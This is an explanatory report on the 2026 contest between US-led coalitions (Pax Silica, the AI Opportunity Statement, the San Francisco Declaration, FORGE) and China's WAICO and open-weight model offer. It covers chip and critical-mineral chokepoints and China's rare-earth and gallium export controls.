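# Rival AI blocs in 2026: China's open models and training offer, and the US-led coalitions for AI and critical minerals

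## What AI is built from, and why two governments are recruiting partners

In 2026 the United States and China each recruited other countries as partners in artificial intelligence (AI). The United States works mainly through Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025, and a linked forum on minerals. China founded a treaty body in Shanghai in July 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and offers partners training, along with AI models that anyone can download. Both governments need partners because building an AI model depends on a long industrial supply chain that no country fully controls.

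That chain is the AI stack. Minerals and energy are at the bottom, followed by chips, the data centres that house them, and finally models and the applications people use.

### Who holds each layer

Mineral supply is usually limited by refining, the work of turning ore into material pure enough for industry, rather than by a shortage of ore, and refining is usually concentrated in China. China mines only 2–8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel ore but refines 47% of the copper and 76% of the cobalt, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland. Chinese companies also own many mines abroad, so the mining figures understate the country's reach. For key minerals other than rare earths, the largest refining country held an average share of 72% in 2025, up from 70% in 2023, according to the International Energy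 Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Chipmakers need only small amounts of materials such as gallium, but China refines more than 90% of the world's gallium, according to the IEA.

Electricity is at the same level of the AI stack, and no state dominates its supply to the others. Data centres draw power from the local grid, so countries with spare electricity have something to bargain with.

Chip design is an American strength. Companies based in the United States took 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. That figure includes chips for products such as cars and washing machines, so it is only a rough guide to AI. The American lead looks larger in processors for AI data centres, where Chinese products are five to ten years behind those of the American designers Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware.

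To make a chip, a factory prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that use it. Every graphics processor that trains AI models depends on ASML's equipment, according to *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (Takshashila Institution, 2026). The company makes few EUV machines. It aimed to ship 60 of its standard model in 2026 and expected to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). By October it had record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and was warning that it could not keep up with demand from AI (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand*, 2026).

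Most of the important factories belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies. It had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%. These shares, too, cover chips of all grades. They probably understate TSMC's share of the advanced ones, because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and has to use older equipment.

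AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips, to feed them data quickly enough. South Korea's SK Hynix held 50% of that market in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Ordinary working memory (DRAM) is less concentrated, though the two Korean companies still took about two thirds of revenue in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint found that the Chinese company CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the DRAM market in a year, but it lists no Chinese company in high-bandwidth memory.

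The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run models, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they have access to more compute than the 5% figure indicates. But Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

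The two countries lead in different kinds of AI models, which sit at the top of the stack. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and keep the best of them on their own servers. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek make the strongest models that anyone can download.

### Using a model and holding its weights

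A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's output is good enough. What a country can do with a model depends largely on who has the file.

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the developer keeps the model and runs it on its own servers. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back. The developer can raise the price, log the traffic, refuse certain requests or close the account, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things.

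With an open-weight model, the hospital or its ministry can download the file and run the model on machines of their choice. They can keep patients' data in the country and train the model further on a local language. The copy keeps working even if relations with the developer's country worsen, because nobody can recall it. Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. Users can train away the safeguards, and a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one.

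A government that holds a model's weights still depends on others. Running a large model at useful speed takes many advanced chips, so a ministry may well run a Chinese model on American processors. The next version comes from the same developer, and an open-weight release need not include the training data or code, which often stay closed.

American companies have tried to ease worries about control by placing data centres abroad while keeping the model weights to themselves. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes Microsoft's promise of "sovereign" data centres for Europe and an OpenAI scheme to help countries build on what the company calls democratic AI. OpenAI said it was running the scheme in coordination with the US government. Some buyers see that coordination as a guarantee of support, but it also creates the dependence that others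 hoped to avoid.

### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

A layer becomes a chokepoint when buyers have few suppliers and would need years to find or build another. That chokepoint gives a government leverage if it can order the suppliers to stop selling. A large market share does not by itself give anyone power over the buyers.

Refining shows why replacing a dominant supplier is slow. According to the IEA, a refinery outside the dominant country costs from 20% to more than 150% extra to build and, on average, about 50% more to run. The supply of specialised machinery is also concentrated. Only one supplier outside China sells the equipment for a key step in making high-performance rare-earth magnets, and its prices are reportedly more than ten times higher.

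Running out of rare earths hurts manufacturers far more than paying more for them. The IEA estimates that tripling their price would add about 0.1% to the cost of a car. But when China put export controls on seven of these metals in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production or stop it for a time. This is why a government can do so much harm by withholding materials worth so little, and why the IEA thinks buyers could afford to pay more for a second source.

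A country can sometimes block sales from factories outside its borders. The whole chip industry relies on American tools, software and parts, and US law claims authority over some foreign-made products that depend on them. Washington can therefore stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making certain chips for Chinese customers. It has also pressed the Dutch government over ASML, a Dutch company that has never had permission to sell its EUV machines to China. In October 2025 China announced similar controls on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology, then suspended them for a year. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would have put about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

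When a government restricts a supply that other countries depend on, it gives its customers a reason to pay for a substitute. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 as new plants opened in the United States and Malaysian output rose. The share could fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects are finished on time, according to the same paper. American export controls have had much the same effect on chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped below 60%, Tom's Hardware reported, and Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least when measured by rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform.

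Lithography has proved much harder to replace. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that a state-backed company in Shanghai now leads Chinese production of older deep-ultraviolet machines. These would replace equipment that ASML is still allowed to sell to China, but the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are the actual chokepoint, remain out of reach. How long leverage lasts therefore has to be estimated separately for each layer.

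### From chip controls to rival offers

The present contest began on 7 October 2022, when the US started requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, imposed the requirement. Third countries mattered then mainly because chips might reach China through them.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted the world's countries into three tiers, each with a different degree of access to American chips. Even countries that were not adversaries of the United States, such as India, Singapore and Malaysia, faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the scheme in May, before companies had to comply, and began promoting chip exports. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and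 software to allies, enforcing export controls on China more strictly, and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies.

China responded within days. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and proposed a new world organization for AI, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in Outlook Business. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, emphasizing open-source development and help for poorer countries. Beijing invited more than 40 countries to talks and offered training programmes, research partnerships and access to Chinese models, but it had not yet presented a charter for the organization.

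American policy towards China was not fully settled. In December 2025, the month Washington launched Pax Silica, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies then waited several months for permission to order it, and that permission covered only particular institutions and uses. A partner that aligned with Washington to get chips could reasonably wonder how long any rule would last.

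### What the two powers want, and what partners want from them

Both powers want foreign markets for their AI. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the main factor in the race is "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Chatham House took the remark as typical of the American approach. Early adoption matters because a ministry that has trained its staff and built its records around one supplier's system will be reluctant to switch. Chinese companies have the same interest, and Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project told Outlook Business that China brings products suited to lower-income countries, which often lack large data centres.

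The United States also wants minerals that have not passed through China, and places with land and electricity for data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has spoken of using it to block China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of building infrastructure abroad. The coalition would do this by denying China the chance to buy ports and transport corridors, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*. China already refines most of the minerals, so it has more use for other governments' votes. Its officials said in 2025 that the new organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Those guidelines would carry more weight if dozens of governments supported them.

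Partners tend to want the stages of production that pay better. Latin America mines about 40% of the world's copper and a quarter of its lithium, but apart from lithium, it refines only around a fifth of the main energy minerals it produces. The IEA estimates that refining much more at home could raise the value the region earns by nearly 50%, to about $220 billion a year by 2035. An offer to buy more ore does little to help countries move into refining. Governments also ask for affordable computing, trained people and some assurance that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a system their hospitals or tax offices rely on.

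That last wish explains much of the reluctance to choose. For decades, many states have kept useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either, which diplomats call hedging. In 2025, Chatham House saw no obvious reason for them to stop. Most economies still used little AI, so a government that waited gave up little. The argument for waiting weakens as adoption grows, because each system in daily use makes it more expensive to change suppliers later.

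### Judging the offers, and the trouble with "bloc"

Arrangements as different as a minerals forum and a training course can be compared by what each promises, what it requires of its members, whom it excludes, and what it had delivered by December 2026.

A declaration can make many promises without obliging anyone to act, and a licence condition on a shipment of chips can decide who may enter a data centre. A group can exclude outsiders openly, by admitting members only by invitation, or indirectly, through rules that shut out any company using the other side's equipment. Announced sums are a poor measure of delivery because governments announce them long before they spend them. Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level, but the IEA warns of a considerable gap between these commitments and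 the money actually paid out.

A "bloc" here is a group of states that coordinate on a technology under one leading power. Most of these groups are looser than the term's Cold War associations of binding duties and unity suggest. In the Pax Silica declaration, as quoted by Gizmodo, signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on parts of the supply chain, which is very soft diplomatic language. Kazakhstan has joined groups on both sides. Companies also still trade across the divide where the law allows. China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, according to TrendForce.

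The word "bloc" can also mislead in the other direction, because membership is a poor measure of dependence. European governments have argued with American technology companies for years and backed their own cloud project, Gaia-X, but Chatham House still expected Europe's reliance on American cloud services to last.

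## Pax Silica: the US-led declaration on AI supply chains

Pax Silica is the main American coalition for AI supply chains. It began on 12 December 2025, when seven governments signed a declaration in Washington. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some press accounts add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which attended the first summit but signed later. The State Department runs the initiative, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it. Very little of the declaration's text is operational, although Helberg told Reuters that it was meant to be "an operational document" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*).

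### What the signatories agreed to

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed all thirteen short paragraphs of the declaration. In the first four, which set out shared beliefs, signatories affirm a commitment to prosperity and economic security, recall President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, and recognise that AI is reshaping supply chains and raising demand for energy, minerals and hardware.

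The signatories declare a "shared vision" of cooperating on incentives, infrastructure and the security of investments. They encourage partnerships across eight layers of the AI stack, from energy and mineral refining up to frontier models and software. Private companies are expected to supply much of the money and skill. NE Global expected early work to include joint ventures and ways for governments to invest together, but the declaration mentions neither.

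For a smaller country, the most valuable line is probably the one on access, under which signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. This falls well short of a guarantee. The text doesn't define a trusted partner, and the United States can still refuse any signatory a licence for chips.

Three paragraphs of the declaration deal with protection. Signatories "understand the importance" of coordinating enforcement of their own rules to keep sensitive technology and critical infrastructure away from "countries or entities of concern". They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices in third countries. They seek to build only networks, cables and data centres that such countries do not control. The text never mentions China, but its complaints about state-backed overcapacity and dumping (selling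 abroad at unfairly low prices) are ones Washington usually makes about Chinese industry. A government that followed the sentence on networks literally would have to stop buying from Chinese telecoms suppliers such as Huawei.

Signatories don't have to follow the declaration exactly as written. A member can keep buying Chinese network equipment, for example, without breaking any obligation. The declaration sets no deadlines or budget, creates no secretariat, and has no rules for admitting members, expelling them or settling disputes.

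A Lithuanian government file of September 2026 contains a milder version of the text, titled simply *Pax Silica Declaration*. This version leaves out the paragraph about Trump and most of the phrases that point towards China.

| December 2025 text | Text in the Lithuanian file |
|---|---|
| "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| "coordinating the enforcement" of policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of policies |
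| control "by countries or entities of concern" | control, with no mention of by whom |
| practices "of third countries" | practices, with no mention of whose |
| "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |

The file does not list signatories, so it is unclear whether later members signed this version or it was a draft for Lithuania. Either way, somebody thought the original wording would be a problem for at least one friendly government, and the milder text would be much easier to defend in Beijing.

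### From seven members to 26 countries and the EU

Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, judging by Helberg's speech at the Hudson Institute. India signed on 20 February, during an AI summit in New Delhi, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

The dates for Sweden and the Philippines are less certain. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), written in March or later, counts eleven signatories, including Sweden but not the Philippines, Finland or Norway. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed those three as members on 25 June.

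In the Atlantic Council's reading, each early member was chosen for something it could supply. Japan and South Korea make chips, Israel and the UK design them, and Australia has minerals. Qatar and the UAE have energy and a lot of capital to invest, India has engineers, and Sweden makes 5G equipment.

The largest group joined around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The European Commission signed for the European Union on 25 June. Helberg announced that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had also joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Dutch signature mattered most for chips because of ASML. The Atlantic Council noted that the Dutch government had chosen not to join earlier in the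 year, despite repeated American approaches.

Some of the new members fit the earlier pattern. Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal. Others are harder to explain. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, had already complained that the criteria for taking part were unclear.

Published totals differ slightly. Helberg spoke of 22 signatories at the summit and 24 a day later, and ITIF counted 25 by August. By early December, Italy, Portugal, Paraguay and El Salvador had joined, and the membership was 26 countries plus the EU. Canada, Estonia and Taiwan were observers. Some of the variation comes from how people count the EU and Taiwan. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Jeffrey Bean of the Washington research group ORF America, puts the June total at 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan".

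### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, commonly called the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives this figure in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), which describes the signatories as "countries and regions".

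Press reports often merge the two lists of signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft US letter against joining China's rival framework and treated the signatories of the declaration and the statement as a single group of 35. Lithuania, for example, signed the statement in June, according to Kauno diena's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje* (2026), but in September its foreign minister was still planning to join the declaration, as Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reported. A count of 35 Pax Silica members therefore includes governments that have agreed to a view of AI policy but may have made no promise about networks or sensitive technology.

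The statement has three priorities. The first is "pro-innovation regulation". Signatories support policies that advance innovation and attract investment, and they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. The second is broader cooperation on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips. The third is private industry, which signatories hope to help with cross-border venture capital, data centres and wider access to compute.

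The statement contains nothing about testing models for dangerous abilities, compensating people whom AI harms or protecting their rights. Its closest reference to these subjects is the phrase "secure and trusted", which it does not define. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", and the statement closely reflects that view.

The declaration doesn't require anyone to repeal a law. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, said that the signatories "commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulations". That is stronger than the declaration's text, in which they only "support" such policies and "aim" at them. Almost any government can describe its rules as good for innovation. Even the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, lists support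 for innovation among its purposes.

Two other phrases could matter more to companies. Signatories will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which suggests a Japanese or Indian firm could sell its products as part of a shared package. The Atlantic Council found, however, that foreign companies appeared ineligible for the US programme that assembles such packages. The statement also supports trusted AI models "including both open and closed-source". That could include open-weight models, but Washington could cite the word "trusted" to object to Chinese ones.

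That month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology. But the restriction showed other governments how quickly Washington could withdraw access to American AI, just as it was asking them to regulate lightly and build on that technology.

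### Which projects have money, a site or a contract

Helberg also announced several projects at the summit, including Pax Pass, a system for moving valuable AI hardware through Panama faster. Another, the Foundry School, will develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, also quotes Helberg on an economic security zone in the Philippines.

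Pax Pass is the furthest along of the projects that depend on American aid. It would let customs officers spend less time on shipments from approved companies. Software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and flag shipments that looked risky. On 12 August the State Department invited bids for a system of this kind, under the name Silicon Highway, with Panama as the first site and up to $50 million available. Applications closed eight days later. There was no confirmed winner by 17 November, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small site that works from official papers. The public listing also gave the programme's total funding as $0, though Bureaucracy Times cautions that this does not prove the money is missing.

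Under the Panama project, a company that the system does not recognise as a trusted shipper could wait longer at the canal than its competitors, and it would need a way to correct mistakes in the data. National customs authorities would still make the decisions. The published plans do not settle who could see the commercial data or how a company could appeal.

The Pax Silica Fund involves a larger sum but has even less backing. On 26 March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Congress must normally appropriate money before an American agency can commit it through a contract or grant and then pay it out. Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the fund's money had been appropriated, committed or paid out.

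Even if all the money arrives, it will be less than 0.5% of what advanced economies committed to critical minerals in 2025, so most of the money for new supply chains would have to come from elsewhere. Helberg launched an investor consortium in March, and at least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times found no sign that this had become a legal requirement.

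By late 2026, the projects had produced a site in Panama, a university partner and a tender, but neither the fund nor the Panama system had a publicly confirmed contract.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at a meeting that Helberg convened. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They are the same ten countries that had joined Pax Silica by the end of February. None of the governments that joined later signed, and neither did the EU.

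The new text is more specific about what members should protect. It covers sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. A shared definition helps because one country's export controls fail if a neighbour does not treat the same item as sensitive.

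The ten signatories also proposed five working groups on innovation-friendly policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. These would give Pax Silica its first mechanism for turning its principles into decisions. The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so any restrictions would need separate national decisions.

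Some of its language is closer to the milder text in the Lithuanian file than to the original. For example, it calls for reducing "excessive" dependencies and for protection from "undue access, influence or control".

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten members of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that leaving China out would raise costs, slow innovation and lose the members' own companies customers. At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department had described it as a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", in a statement carried by LatestLY. Both descriptions are partly right. The declarations do not stop any member from trading with China, but they are meant to move certain kinds of trade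 away from it. The newspaper's warning about costs is reasonable, since refineries outside China usually cost more to build and run.

### Helberg's case for the coalition

Helberg argued at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 3 February that the layers of the supply chain depend on one another (transcript, *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, 2026). Mines need customers, and those customers are manufacturers, so he wanted the countries with the most advanced factories in one group, where they could coordinate agreements to buy the output of new mines in advance.

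Helberg also argued that China's dominance had destroyed normal competition, because a private refinery cannot survive if a state-backed rival can flood the market whenever the refinery opens. This is plausible, but he overstated China's share when he said that the country produced "between 90 and a hundred percent of the world's refined minerals". That is true of gallium but not of cobalt, and China refines less than half of the world's copper.

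Helberg preferred to use tariffs, tax relief and faster permits to persuade companies to build the alternative at their own expense, rather than have Washington pay for it directly, because American companies can invest far more than the State Department can. He thought it would be "futile" to match China project by project and wanted to use AI and autonomous machines to build better logistics, such as the Panama system. This approach helps explain the small public budget, but it also makes the coalition depend on companies finding the projects profitable.

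Helberg avoided saying that members would have to choose between the United States and China. He accepted that many partners had relationships with China and said his main concern was to keep the transport routes American companies rely on out of the hands of "a foreign military". He also offered to help countries learn how to screen foreign investments. At that stage, at least, he was asking partners to guard against particular risks and could accept the rest of their trade with China.

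Helberg was much less accommodating on digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run essential digital systems without another state's permission. Many governments pursue it by building their own AI infrastructure. In June he called that effort "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Yet in late February he had affirmed the need for AI exports that support other countries' sovereign ambitions, the Atlantic Council reported. The two positions are compatible only if sovereignty means running American technology within a country's own borders.

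The attack has some merit, because dozens of governments building small copies of the same systems would waste money and probably end up with worse models. But a government can make itself safer without copying everything. It may need only enough local capacity to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Helberg also has an interest in discouraging home-grown systems. He said in his Hudson Institute speech that the United States had to ensure that "American-led systems are the global default", and every home-grown system makes that harder.

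The order against Anthropic weakened his argument further. After the order, the EU stressed the importance of digital sovereignty, Axios reported. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He thought it was too early to judge how decisions like the Anthropic order would affect that goal. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

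### How the coalition measures up

The Atlantic Council thought Pax Silica needed three things to succeed. The first was money for refining minerals in the countries that mine them. It argued that the coalition could not rely on Australia and India alone, and that signing agreements with mining countries while processing their ore elsewhere would repeat old mistakes. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have since joined, which partly fixes the membership problem, but the money has not followed. The Pax Silica Fund would be the obvious place for it, but most American work on minerals runs through FORGE, a separate forum. The Atlantic Council had warned against keeping the two efforts apart.

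The second was skilled workers. The Atlantic Council wanted an agreement letting engineers and technicians move easily between member countries, mutual recognition of qualifications, and joint training. The Foundry School covers a small part of this. Its curriculum may help in a few years, but it will not give a Korean chip engineer permission to work at an American factory now.

Its third condition was common standards. Companies can sell the same AI product in several countries more cheaply if those countries accept the same tests and documents. The AI Opportunity Statement expresses a shared attitude to regulation but sets no standards. Drafting some is probably the most useful thing the proposed working group on policy could do.

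That group would immediately face the question of European law. During its trade disputes with Washington in 2025, the EU maintained that its digital laws were not negotiable. It could sign the declaration without giving way because nothing in the text affects those laws. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to "the EU's tech sovereignty" and links it to a new package of sovereignty measures, including a second Chips Act. The EU therefore joined Helberg's coalition to pursue tech sovereignty, which he was criticising that week.

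Pax Silica's signatories can easily tolerate that kind of disagreement because the declaration is non-binding, but it would be harder to ignore if they began to agree on common rules. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, published in Spain before the EU signed, warned that the United States defines the political, monetary and regulatory rules under which the coalition operates. It also suggested that Washington preferred to deal with individual European capitals, starting with the Dutch. Seven EU countries have now signed alongside the Commission, but none is among the ten governments that proposed the working groups. If the groups stay that small, the EU will keep its own laws but have little say in what the coalition adopts.

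Another weakness is that mines, refineries and chip factories need investment over five to ten years, while partners can count on the present American policy for about three. Bean argues in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that American tariffs make investing even less attractive, because they fall on some of the countries that Washington is asking to invest. Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. It has grown quickly, in part because joining requires little of members, but a company deciding whether to build a refinery needs firmer commitments.

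## The critical-minerals coalition and China's rare-earth controls

In February 2026 the United States launched FORGE, its separate forum for minerals, and a stockpile called Project Vault. It also proposed minimum prices that several countries would enforce together. All three respond to China's dominance of refining and to the export controls it has tightened since 2023.

### What AI hardware needs

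A graphics processor contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*. Gallium, germanium, rare earths and copper matter most here, because China dominates the supply or because data centres use a lot of them.

Gallium compounds handle high power, high frequencies and light better than silicon. Data centres use them in power supplies and in the lasers that carry data between servers. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Schnebele (2026) reports that integrated circuits account for 73% of US gallium consumption, and lasers, LEDs and similar devices for almost all the rest. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, the raw metal before purification. The market is tiny, with the United States importing only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025.

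Optical fibre is the largest use of germanium in the United States, ahead of infrared lenses, chips and solar cells, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). China is the largest producer, but its exact share is uncertain because few companies publish their output.

The rare earths are 17 metals, and four of them (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) go into the strongest permanent magnets. Hard drives and cooling fans contain these magnets. So do chipmaking machines, where dysprosium keeps the magnets strong at high temperatures, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Another rare earth, yttrium, protects the inside of the chambers where chipmakers etch silicon.

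China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90% and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026). Twenty years ago it made about half of the magnets. Estimates of the refining share vary with the year and the metals counted. S&P Global (2026) puts China's share at 84% for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide, the main ingredient of the magnets.

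Copper carries the electricity in cables, transformers and server wiring. China has about half of the world's copper smelting capacity, up from around 15% in 2005, according to the IEA.

| Mineral | Main use in AI hardware | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power chips, lasers for data links | By-product, so no separate mining | 99% of primary metal |
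| Germanium | Optical fibre | By-product, so no separate mining | Largest producer, no reliable figure |
| Magnet rare earths | Hard drives, fans, chipmaking machines | About 60% | 84% to over 90% |
| Copper | Cables, transformers, wiring | Under 10% | 47% |

Metals produced as by-products are hard to replace. Producers recover gallium mainly while processing aluminium ore and germanium while processing zinc or coal, so increasing gallium supply depends on existing alumina refineries adding recovery equipment, not on new gallium mines. Several other minor metals come from copper, zinc and lead smelters, and each smelter that closes reduces their potential supply. Smelters outside China are struggling. Mines normally pay smelters a fee to process their ore, but the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026, the lowest level ever agreed, and smelters outside China were running at less than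 70% of capacity in 2025, the IEA reports.

### How much of the agenda concerns AI

AI accounts for very little of the demand for critical minerals by weight. Data centres' needs in 2030 would equal about 2% of 2024 world demand for copper and silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, according to IEA figures quoted in The Oregon Group's investor newsletter *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. Batteries, power grids, wind turbines and solar panels drove the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). The agency expects energy technologies to remain the largest source of growth to 2040. Governments list lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite as critical mostly for reasons other than AI.

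Many of the American measures are meant to secure supplies for weapons. In July 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on military supply chains, and from 1 January 2027 the United States will bar Chinese rare-earth magnets from its military equipment. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defence contractors, said complying would be nearly impossible without waivers because few factories outside China make the specialised magnets in quantity, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

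The companies that showed early interest in Project Vault are a similar mixture. They included Clarios, GE Vernova, Western Digital and Boeing, according to Mercuria, a trading company that supplies the stockpile. Clarios makes car batteries and Boeing makes aircraft, but Western Digital's hard drives go into data centres, and GE Vernova's gas turbines power some of them.

AI is more exposed to shortages than tonnage suggests, though, because chip factories can't easily do without the small amounts of yttrium and dysprosium they use. The AI industry also competes with much larger buyers for copper and magnets, so shortages of those materials affect it too. The minerals coalition would exist without AI, but AI companies would benefit from it, especially in the supply of gallium and of the materials that chipmaking machines use.

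### China's controls, from licences to goods made abroad

China has built its controls in layers, and it has suspended only some of them.

| Began | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, by ban | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | All dual-use goods to the US military, by ban | In force |
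| April 2025 | Seven medium and heavy rare earths, by licence | In force, with general licences for some exporters |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, processing technology, battery materials and some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. An exporter of a material that requires a license must apply to China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), usually with details of who will use it and for what. The ministry can refuse the application or delay its decision.

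The controls on germanium worked as intended. According to Tolcin, China's exports of the metal fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025, while the European price rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds.

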